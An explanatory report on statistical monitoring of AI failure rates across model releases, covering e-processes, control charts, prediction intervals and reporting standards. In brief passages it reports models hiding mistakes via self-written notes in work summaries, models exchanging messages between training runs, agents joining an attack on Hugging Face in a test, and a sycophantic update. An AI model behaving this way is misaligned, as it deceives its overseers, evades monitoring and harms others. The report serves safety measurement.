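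E-processes let a developer check the data repeatedly without increasing the risk of a false alarm beyond a set limit. An e-process is like the money held by a gambler who starts with one unit and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, whatever rule decides when to stop. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/α units is then at most α. If the developer raises an alarm at 20 units, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%.

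Suppose the hypothesis is that the failure rate is at most 10 per 100,000, and the developer bets that it is 20. After K failures in n turns, the evidence is:

E = 2^K × e^(−0.0001n)

Each failure doubles the evidence, and each turn reduces it slightly. If the first day has 5 failures in 50,000 turns, the failures multiply the evidence by 32 and the turns multiply it by 0.0067, which gives 0.2. With 12 failures in the same number of turns, the result is 28, which is enough for an alarm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a similar likelihood ratio for scores that a verifier gives to each step of a model's answer. The developer has to estimate that ratio from labelled examples, which weakens the guarantee.

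An e-process that starts on the day of release is slow to detect a later change. After 60 ordinary days, the evidence in our example would typically have shrunk to about 10^(−40). If the rate then doubled, the evidence would take about seven weeks to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay because its sum can't fall below zero. Apart from that limit and the rounding of k, the sum is the base-2 logarithm of the same evidence. However, the CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm. E-detectors are a related family of methods that guarantee a minimum average time between false alarms.

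#### A confidence sequence for rare failures

Confidence sequences apply the same idea to estimates, but some versions are useless for rare failures. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses a sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality. With error probability δ, its half-width after n samples is:

√[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

With δ = 0.05 and a million samples, this comes to 0.00183, or 183 per 100,000. If the measured failure rate is 10, the upper limit is 193. Reducing the half-width to 10 would take about 350 million turns. (The formula is also slightly too narrow to hold at every sample size for outcomes near 50%, so a fully valid version would be wider still.)

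Hoeffding's inequality is so imprecise here because it allows for the largest possible variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which occurs at a rate of 50%. At 10 failures per 100,000, the standard deviation of a single outcome is 50 times smaller than at 50%. Mohandas tested the method by repeatedly sampling answers from a hosted Llama-3.3-70B model. The limit on invalid answers was 40%, and wide intervals matter less at a rate that high. The reported average of 9.3 samples to approve an easy question doesn't fit the formula, which requires at least 17 samples even if every answer is valid.

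A better sequence for rare failures uses their actual likelihood. Instead of betting on one alternative rate, the developer spreads the bets over many, with exponentially declining weights and a mean of r₀. The evidence against a candidate rate r is then:

E(r) = K! × e^(nr) / [n r₀ × (nr)^K × (1 + 1/(n r₀))^(K+1)]

The 95% confidence sequence contains every r for which E(r) is below 20. With 100 failures in a million turns and r₀ set at 10 per 100,000, it runs from 7.1 to 13.6 per 100,000. The exact interval for a single planned look runs from 8.1 to 12.2, so allowing looks at any time widens the interval relatively little. The developer must choose r₀ before seeing the data. A poor choice makes the sequence wider but does not invalidate it.

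#### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee allows for repeated looks at the data but not for clustered failures. If one user triggers five failures in quick succession, the evidence in the earlier formula rises by a factor of 32, which can be enough to set off an alarm. Ordinary variation can also cause alarms. If the rate normally varies between 7 and 13 per 100,000, it will violate a hypothesis of at most 10, and the alarm will be formally correct but not useful in practice. To address both problems, a developer can count each affected user once, measure exposure in users, and test against the top of the ordinary range.

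*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (Han and Qu, 2026) shows how badly these methods can behave on real data. The paper used one to monitor the errors of time-series forecasts on five public datasets. The method assumes that the errors are exchangeable, that is, their order carries no information. On artificial data that met this assumption, the method raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. On the real data, without any added errors, it raised one in all 135 runs, when about 7 would be expected if the assumption held. Two e-detectors also raised alarms in all 135.

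Some of these alarms may reflect real changes, since Han and Qu do not claim that the real data were stationary. But the full system also raised alarms in all 60 runs on artificial data that contained no change. Its alarms altered the forecasts that the monitor was checking. The study did not involve language models, but a developer who adjusts safety filters after each alarm creates a similar loop. Replaying the monitor on several weeks of ordinary traffic would show how often it raises alarms.

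### Baselines that move

A developer can reduce false alarms by recalculating the baseline from recent data, but the chart may then treat a deterioration as normal. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and moving baselines in a simulation of five agents that answered questions and learned from one another. Ordinary learning caused repeated alarms with a fixed baseline, but the chart mostly stayed within its limits when the baseline was calculated from the previous 200 steps.

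They then made one agent gradually replace up to 75% of its answers with a fixed phrase. When the change took 10 steps, the moving chart clearly detected it. When the change took 800 steps, the limits moved with the system and the chart mostly missed it, even though the other agents' accuracy fell and stayed lower. Helm and colleagues also prove that once a lasting shift fills the whole baseline window, the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. The same applies to a CUSUM with a moving baseline.

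The proof assumes independent observations from a stable process, which the paper acknowledges did not hold even in its simulation. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but a simple function replaced the model for the 100 repeated runs of each scenario. The paper did not test the charts on a deployed system. Its method also used later observations to calculate earlier points, which a live monitor can't do. Still, the central result follows from how a moving baseline works and applies equally to failure rates.

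Suppose a model's failure rate rises by 1% a day, doubling from 10 to 20 per 100,000 in 70 days. By then, a chart with a fixed baseline has a 30% chance of an alarm each day. With a 28-day moving baseline, the daily chance is only 1.4%, because the baseline has also risen, to about 17 per 100,000.

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026), written for an invited discussion in a statistics journal, makes a broader case for this kind of monitoring. Xie proposes reducing each interaction to a score and raising an alarm when a statistic based on the scores crosses a limit. Xie also suggests that when conditions change, the developer may need to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them. This is sensible advice for a model that changes often, but the paper reports no experiments and gives no rule for deciding when a new baseline is acceptable.

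### Resetting the baseline after an update

An update can be a good reason to reset the baseline, but an alarm without a known cause is not. If the developer resets the baseline whenever alarms become frequent, the chart will stop raising them even though no one has found the problem. Each reset should therefore correspond to a recorded version change.

Until the new version has enough data for its own baseline, the developer should keep comparing it with the old version's limits. The CUSUM can start at 3 instead of 0 on the first day, so that it reacts faster to an update that is worse from the start. In our example, this cuts the average time to detect a doubling from 2.6 days to 1.8, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 182 days to 173.

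Twenty-five quiet days are enough to calculate new limits but not to show that the update is harmless. At 50,000 graded turns a day, they provide 1.25 million turns. If the old version has a similar number of graded turns, that is enough to reliably detect a 50% increase from 10 failures per 100,000 turns, but not a 20% increase. Before resetting the limits, the developer should calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old and decide whether its upper end is tolerable. If the rate has clearly risen and the developer accepts the increase because of other benefits, the chart should show the old rate and the reason for the decision next to the new baseline.

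Developers also need to reset the control limits after an improvement. If an update halves the failure rate to 5 per 100,000 and the developer keeps the old limits, a later update could double the rate back to 10 per 100,000 without producing a signal on the chart.

All these checks can miss a series of small increases. If each of seven updates raises the failure rate by 10%, no single comparison is likely to detect it, but the rate nearly doubles. The developer therefore needs a second chart that no update resets, with a limit based on the highest rate it will accept. If the limit is 15 per 100,000, a confidence sequence for each version can show when the rate is clearly above that. The developer should also compare each new version with the earliest one for which it has reliable counts, using the same definition of failure and, where possible, the same prompts.

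## Estimating tail risk when versions and traffic keep changing

A developer who starts a new count for each version gets one failure rate per release. In this section, tail risk means a failure with a low average rate, together with the chance that a future version's rate is much higher. Williams and colleagues measured the following rates per 100,000 turns in four GPT-5 releases. The last two columns are calculations explained below.

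| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Standard deviation of the logs | 95% interval for a fifth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 1.65 | 0.003 to 320 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 0.72 | 0.5 to 86 |
| Hateful content | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 0.60 | 3 to 200 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 0.47 | 3 to 98 |
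| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 0.35 | 15 to 186 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 0.34 | 7 to 77 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 0.32 | 25 to 238 |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.24 | 5 to 26 |
| Unsafe assistance with self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 0.19 | 2.5 to 9.7 |

Some categories hardly changed over the four releases, while the rate of extremist content rose and fell by large factors. Extremist content, sexual content involving minors, hateful content and harassment all rose with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. This could be a coincidence, since patterns are easy to find in nine short series, but it may also mean that one change in a model affects several kinds of failure.

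### Variation within a release

Failure rates also vary from week to week while a release is in use. Williams and colleagues found more variation within a release than between adjacent releases for the median category. Above the 75th percentile, variation between releases was greater, so the largest changes came with new releases. They excluded weeks with less than half the usual sample, as well as GPT-5.4, because its data covered too little of its deployment.

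Some of the weekly variation comes from changes OpenAI made to system prompts and other settings during each release, so the variation doesn't show that the choice of week usually matters more than the choice of model.

Counting error also inflates the weekly variation. The paper lists about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 over 52 days, or about 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from that sample, a typical week contained about five cases of hateful content. Even at a constant rate, the highest of seven such weeks would typically have about 8 cases and the lowest about 2. That fourfold difference is larger than the real change between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which was a factor of 2.2.

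### A model of the log rate

A simple model separates these sources of variation. Let r be the failure rate of version v in period t, n the number of graded turns and K the number of failures:

ln r = μ + a(v) + b(t)

K ~ Poisson(n × r)

Here μ is the typical level for this kind of failure, a(v) is the version effect and b(t) is the time effect, which includes changes in traffic. Logarithms are convenient because failure rates tend to change by factors, and a doubling adds the same amount (0.69) whether the rate starts at 1 or 100. If the version and time effects have standard deviations σ_a and σ_b, the variance of a measured log rate is approximately:

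σ_a² + σ_b² + D/K

D is the design effect for clustering, equal to 1 when failures are independent. Grading more turns reduces only the last term.

For hateful content, the logs of the four rates are 2.43, 3.64, 2.88 and 3.66. Their mean is 3.15, which corresponds to a rate of 23 per 100,000, and their standard deviation is 0.60. A 95% prediction interval for the measured rate of a fifth version has to allow for variation between versions and for the uncertainty in the mean:

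3.15 ± 3.18 × 0.60 × √(1 + 1/4) = 3.15 ± 2.14

Converted back from logarithms, the interval runs from about 3 to 200 per 100,000. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96 because four points give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation.

Counting error contributes little to this width. With the listed sample sizes, it is about 21% for GPT-5, 11% for GPT-5.1, 17% for GPT-5.2 and 6% for GPT-5.4, or somewhat more if failures cluster. If OpenAI had graded every conversation and eliminated this error, the interval would still run from about 3 to 190.

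The uncertainty therefore depends mainly on which rate the developer wants to know. For GPT-5.4 during the two weeks of measurement, the rate of hateful content was 39.0, with an interval of about 34 to 44. If σ_b is 0.2 (an invented figure), the interval for the same version a few months later widens to about 22 to 69. For an unknown fifth version, the interval is 3 to 200.

OpenAI measured each release only in its own weeks, so we can't determine from the published rates how much of the 0.60 comes from versions and how much from time. To separate them, a developer has to run two versions in the same week or, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* suggests, on a fixed set of production conversations.

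### How fragile the interval is

Four points say very little about how much versions differ. The 95% interval for the standard deviation itself runs from 0.34 to 2.2. At the lower end, a typical version differs from the average by a factor of 1.4, and at the upper end by a factor of 9. More versions would help, though slowly:

| Versions measured, if the mean and standard deviation stay the same | 95% prediction interval, per 100,000 |
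|---|---|
| 4 | 3 to 200 |
| 10 | 6 to 98 |
| 20 | 6 to 85 |
| Unlimited | 7 to 76 |

The calculation also assumes that the version effects follow a normal distribution, and four points are too few to test this. The assumption matters most for very bad versions. If the standard deviation were exactly 0.60, a version ten times worse than the typical one would appear about once in 15,000 releases. Allowing for uncertainty in the standard deviation raises that to once in 48. If bad releases come from occasional blunders instead of many small changes, versions this bad could be far more common than either estimate.

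The method is unreliable for extremist content. A rate of 0.1 per 100,000 is less than one failure in the listed 200,000 conversations, and the unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15. Yet the logarithm of this rate still strongly affects the result. Fitting the Poisson model to the counts is better because it gives an uncertain count little weight.

By contrast, the four self-harm rates vary less than counting error alone would produce, so the best estimate of σ_a is zero. But if σ_a were 0.4, four rates this similar would still occur about 7% of the time, so a developer shouldn't promise that the next version will have the same rate.

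Combining categories gives a better estimate of the spread. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories, whose rates changed by a median factor of about 1.5 from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. This corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural log of the change between two versions. Applying that spread to the latest rate of hateful content gives a range of 12 to 126 per 100,000 for the next version. The range is probably too narrow, because hateful content has varied more than most categories. If the categories rise and fall together, they also provide less information about the spread than 20 independent categories would.

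All these intervals assume that the next version is another draw from the same population. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* dates from November 2026, so the four measured releases are already well out of date. Changes between generations can be large. During training, OpenAI's monitors found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes wrote instructions to itself, in summaries of its own work, to hide mistakes or other unwanted behaviour. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, a Romanian news report, puts the rate at 2.15% of monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra, an eightfold difference. These rates are from training and may differ in use.

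### Averages over good and bad releases

A developer may also want to know the average rate over many future versions. Suppose 99 of 100 versions fail once in a million turns and one fails once in a thousand. If all have equal exposure, the average is:

(99 × 1 + 1 × 1,000) / 100 = about 11 per million

The one bad version causes 91% of all failures. An evaluator who tests ten of the hundred versions, chosen at random, has a 90% chance of missing it and, if so, would estimate the average failure rate at 1 per million. The typical version's failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people are harmed.

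The same is true of less extreme distributions. If the log rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the mean rate is e^(σ²/2) times the median. Using the σ for each category, the mean is 1.2 times the median for hateful content and 3.9 times the median for extremist content.

Versions seldom have equal exposure, and developers usually withdraw a bad one early. The average should therefore weight each version's rate r(v) by the number of turns n(v) it handled:

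average rate = Σ n(v) × r(v) / Σ n(v)

Suppose the product handles 100 million turns a day and each good version runs for 30 days. The 99 good versions together then produce 297,000 failures. The number from the bad version depends on how soon the developer withdraws it.

| Use of the bad version before withdrawal | Failures it causes | Average over all turns, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, all users | 3 million | 11 |
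| 3 days, all users | 300,000 | 2.0 |
| 1 day, all users | 100,000 | 1.3 |
| 1 day, 1% of users | 1,000 | 1.0 |

Cutting the time to withdrawal from 30 days to three reduces the average more than making all 99 good versions perfect would. But a developer can withdraw a version only after someone notices the failure. In two of the cases Mediafax describes, both involving internal models, OpenAI discovered the behaviour 10 and 22 days after it occurred. With a delay of 22 days, the average in the example would be 8.3 per million.

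Even frequent failures may not be discovered quickly. OpenAI took several days to reverse the sycophantic GPT-4o update, although users could see the problem in ordinary conversations. A subtle failure that no grader checks for could continue for as long as the version is deployed. Developers should therefore estimate the time to withdrawal separately for each kind of failure.

### Reweighting for a change in traffic

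If a developer knows how the mix of uses is changing, it can adjust an old estimate. It divides traffic into types, measures the failure rate in each, and averages the rates using the new shares. Here is an invented sample of 200,000 turns:

| Type of use | Failures found | Rate per 100,000 | Old share | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and general questions | 7 in 140,000 | 5 | 70% | 50% |
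| Health and relationships | 8 in 20,000 | 40 | 10% | 10% |
| Agent tasks | 8 in 40,000 | 20 | 20% | 40% |

The old rate is 11.5 failures per 100,000. With the expected traffic shares, it becomes 0.5 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 14.5 per 100,000. The standard error rises from 2.4 to 3.3 because the new estimate depends more on the eight failures in agent tasks. Grading extra agent tasks in advance would reduce the standard error.

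Reweighting corrects only for changes in each type's share of traffic. If people start giving agents longer and riskier tasks, the failure rate within that type will rise, and reweighting won't correct for the increase. Narrower types reduce this problem but leave fewer failures in each to estimate a rate from. A new use has no measured rate. If it makes up 5% of traffic and fails 200 times per 100,000 turns, it adds 10 failures per 100,000 turns to the overall rate.

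Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict which borrowers will repay their mortgages early. The models' accuracy at ranking loans varied from month to month. To test how much of this variation could occur without a change in the link between scores and early repayment, Xu kept each month's actual loans and number of early repayments, but used a fixed link to simulate which loans were repaid early. For a regularly retrained model, this reproduced 78% of the variance in accuracy from 2004 to 2015 and 70% in later years, though the 95% intervals were wide (57–100% and 48–100%). Loans are much simpler than conversations, but the result is a reason to check the mix of traffic and the role of chance before attributing a bad month to the model.

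### Long and short data windows

The developer also has to decide how far back the data should go. Williams and colleagues sampled from long windows, which cover more kinds of use and are less sensitive to seasonal changes, although more recent data might have worked better. Their GPT-5.2 window, for example, included Christmas and New Year, when people may use ChatGPT differently than they do in March.

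The best window depends on how common the failure is. Suppose the log rate drifts at random, with a standard deviation of δ per week, and the developer finds λ failures a week. If the average of the last w weeks serves as the forecast for next week, the squared relative error is about:

1/(λw) + δ² × (w + 1)(2w + 1)/(6w)

The first part is counting error, which falls as the window grows. The second is the error from drift, which rises. With a drift of 10% a week, the total error is:

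| Window | 1,000 failures a week | 10 failures a week | 1 failure a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 4 weeks | 14% | 21% | 52% |
| 13 weeks | 22% | 24% | 35% |
| 26 weeks | 30% | 31% | 36% |

The best window is roughly √(3/(λδ²)) weeks, though this formula is only a rough guide when the window contains very few failures. It gives a week or less for the most common failure, about five weeks for the next most common, and about 17 for the rarest, so a single window will suit some categories badly.

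A version may not last long enough to fill the ideal window. The sampling period for GPT-5.1 was only four weeks. A developer who needs 17 weeks of data on a rare failure has to include data from older versions, and then the version effect adds to the error.

### Users and attackers who adapt

The drift in this calculation is random, but some traffic changes in response to the model. Xie points out that users adapt to earlier replies, which makes it hard to treat successive prompts as interchangeable. For example, people who get bad legal answers may stop asking legal questions. The measured failure rate then falls even though the model hasn't improved, and it may rise again if an update leads those users to return.

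Attackers, by contrast, send more of the prompts that cause failures. If someone posts one of model B's risky prompts online, and such prompts rise from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,000 of all prompts, the failure rate rises from 1 to 50 per 100,000 without any change to the model.

Attackers also retry. Suppose a new filter stops 90% of harmful requests that previously succeeded. The failure rate per attempt falls tenfold, but if each attacker makes ten different attempts and the filter has an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, about 65% of attackers still succeed at least once. Developers should therefore report deliberate attacks separately and count successful attackers as well as failed turns. Past traffic cannot put an upper limit on what attackers will try next.

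### Estimates after a patch

Developers often patch a model because they have just seen it fail, and this can bias later estimates in several ways.

Regression to the mean can make an ineffective patch look effective. Suppose a model averages 5 failures a week and the developer ships a patch after any week with at least 9. Those weeks average 9.8 failures. Even if the patches do nothing, the weeks that follow will average 5, so the patches will appear to cut failures by about half. To measure a patch's effect, the developer should compare the patched and unpatched versions on the same new prompts, or use a long period before the bad week as the baseline.

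Reusing the prompts that revealed a problem can make the patched model look safer than it is. If a model fails on 20 of 200,000 prompts and the developer trains it until it passes all 20, a retest on the same 200,000 prompts may find no failures. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of 1.5 failures per 100,000. But if the training fixed only 30% of similar failures in wider traffic, the true rate is 7 per 100,000. The rule of three is valid only for prompts that played no part in the patch.

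The old version's estimated failure rate may also be too high because of when the developer withdrew it. If the developer withdraws a version at its fifth failure, dividing 5 by the number of turns overestimates the failure rate by 25% on average, because the count always ends on a failure. Using 4 instead of 5 removes this bias.

Failures that developers have fixed still belong in the record used to forecast the next version. That version may bring a new fault of its own, and the history of fixed faults is the best evidence of how often this happens. Dropping a fixed failure is reasonable when estimating how often that particular fault will recur.

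A patch can also hide a failure without removing it. OpenAI notes that when safeguards block unwanted actions, they limit what it can learn about how models would act without them. If a filter stops 99% of harmful answers, users see a hundredth as many, but the model still produces them at the same rate. The developer should measure both rates, because the filter may fail or an update may remove it.

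### Common-cause failures

In a common-cause failure, one fault produces many failures at once. A broken safety filter or a bad system prompt can affect every user of a model on the same day. This is an extreme form of clustering, and it can make even a very large sample misleading.

Suppose a model produces 10 unrelated failures a day, and a shared fault that occurs once a year on average causes another 3,650 failures in a single day. The long-run average is 20 failures a day, half of them from the shared fault. But a given year has a 37% chance of having no such fault. After a year like that, the developer has counted about 3,650 failures and would calculate a narrow 95% interval of 9.7 to 10.3 a day, even though the true average is 20.

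The developer can estimate the rate of unrelated failures well from that year's data, but learns almost nothing about the rate of the shared fault because it never occurred during the year. By the rule of three, the fault could occur up to three times a year, which would put the average at 40 failures a day.

Counting events instead of failures is also misleading, because a fault that causes 3,650 failures counts the same as a single bad reply. During a test in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in a single attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which is one event but hundreds of failures if we count each agent. A developer should report the number of separate events and the number of failures in each.

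Agents that can communicate make such events more likely. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found that models in training had used an internal system to exchange messages between separate runs, and acknowledged that this could undermine the assumption that training and evaluation examples are independent. An evaluator who tests 1,000 agents that share notes may have far fewer than 1,000 independent observations.

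Overlapping categories can also cause one event to be counted several times. *Wink* (2026) describes a coding agent whose developers ran automatic classifiers for misbehaviour on 10% of daily traffic, about 8,000 task records. About 35% of tasks with a failed tool call also had another kind of misbehaviour, as did about 55% of tasks in which the agent did not follow instructions. Adding up the categories would therefore count many tasks more than once.

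### What a report should state

There is no common standard for publishing such results. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose individual cases and came with six incident reports. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* quotes the company as saying that no industry-wide framework with explicit standards exists. OpenAI also said the six reports should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Incident reports can explain how a failure happened, but estimating its rate also requires knowing the exposure and searching systematically for other cases.

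A report of a changing failure rate should include at least the following:

- **Definition and grader.** Give the exact wording, the grader's version and its estimated error rates. Show how the result changes under a stricter or looser definition.
- **Counts.** Give the number of failures, graded turns, affected users and separate events, and say which traffic the sample excludes.
- **Versions and dates.** List every change to the model, system prompt, tools and filters during the count.
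- **Traffic.** Give the share and failure rate of each main type of use, so that readers can reweight the result. Report deliberate attacks separately.
- **Two intervals.** Give one for the measured version and period and another for the next version. State how many versions the second is based on.
- **Resolution.** State the smallest change that the measurement could reliably detect.
- **Withdrawn versions and patches.** Keep bad releases in the record, with their exposure and the time to discovery and withdrawal. Say what prompted each patch and whether the later data are new.

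How failure is defined can change which model looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled 9,000 answers per model to 90 prompts and applied three definitions of failure. The narrowest covered only harmful answers, the next added answers that should have been refusals, and the broadest added gibberish. GPT-OSS 20B produced gibberish 6.1% of the time, while Gemma 3N produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.1% of the time. The ratios between the models' failure rates therefore changed with the definition. The paper forecasts incidents by multiplying a failure rate by the expected number of requests, so its forecasts also depend on the definition.

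Studies also often omit their resolution, the smallest change they could detect. Kaplan reviewed several earlier studies of changes in model behaviour and found that none stated it. Without it, readers can't tell whether "no change" means that the rate was stable or that the test was too small to show a difference.

For hateful content in GPT-5.4, a short version might read: "There were about 273 failures in 700,000 graded turns between 12 and 26 March 2026, or 39.0 per 100,000 (95% interval 34 to 44, assuming independent failures). These figures exclude business, API and coding traffic. Based on four releases, the rate for the next version could be anywhere from 3 to 200 per 100,000."
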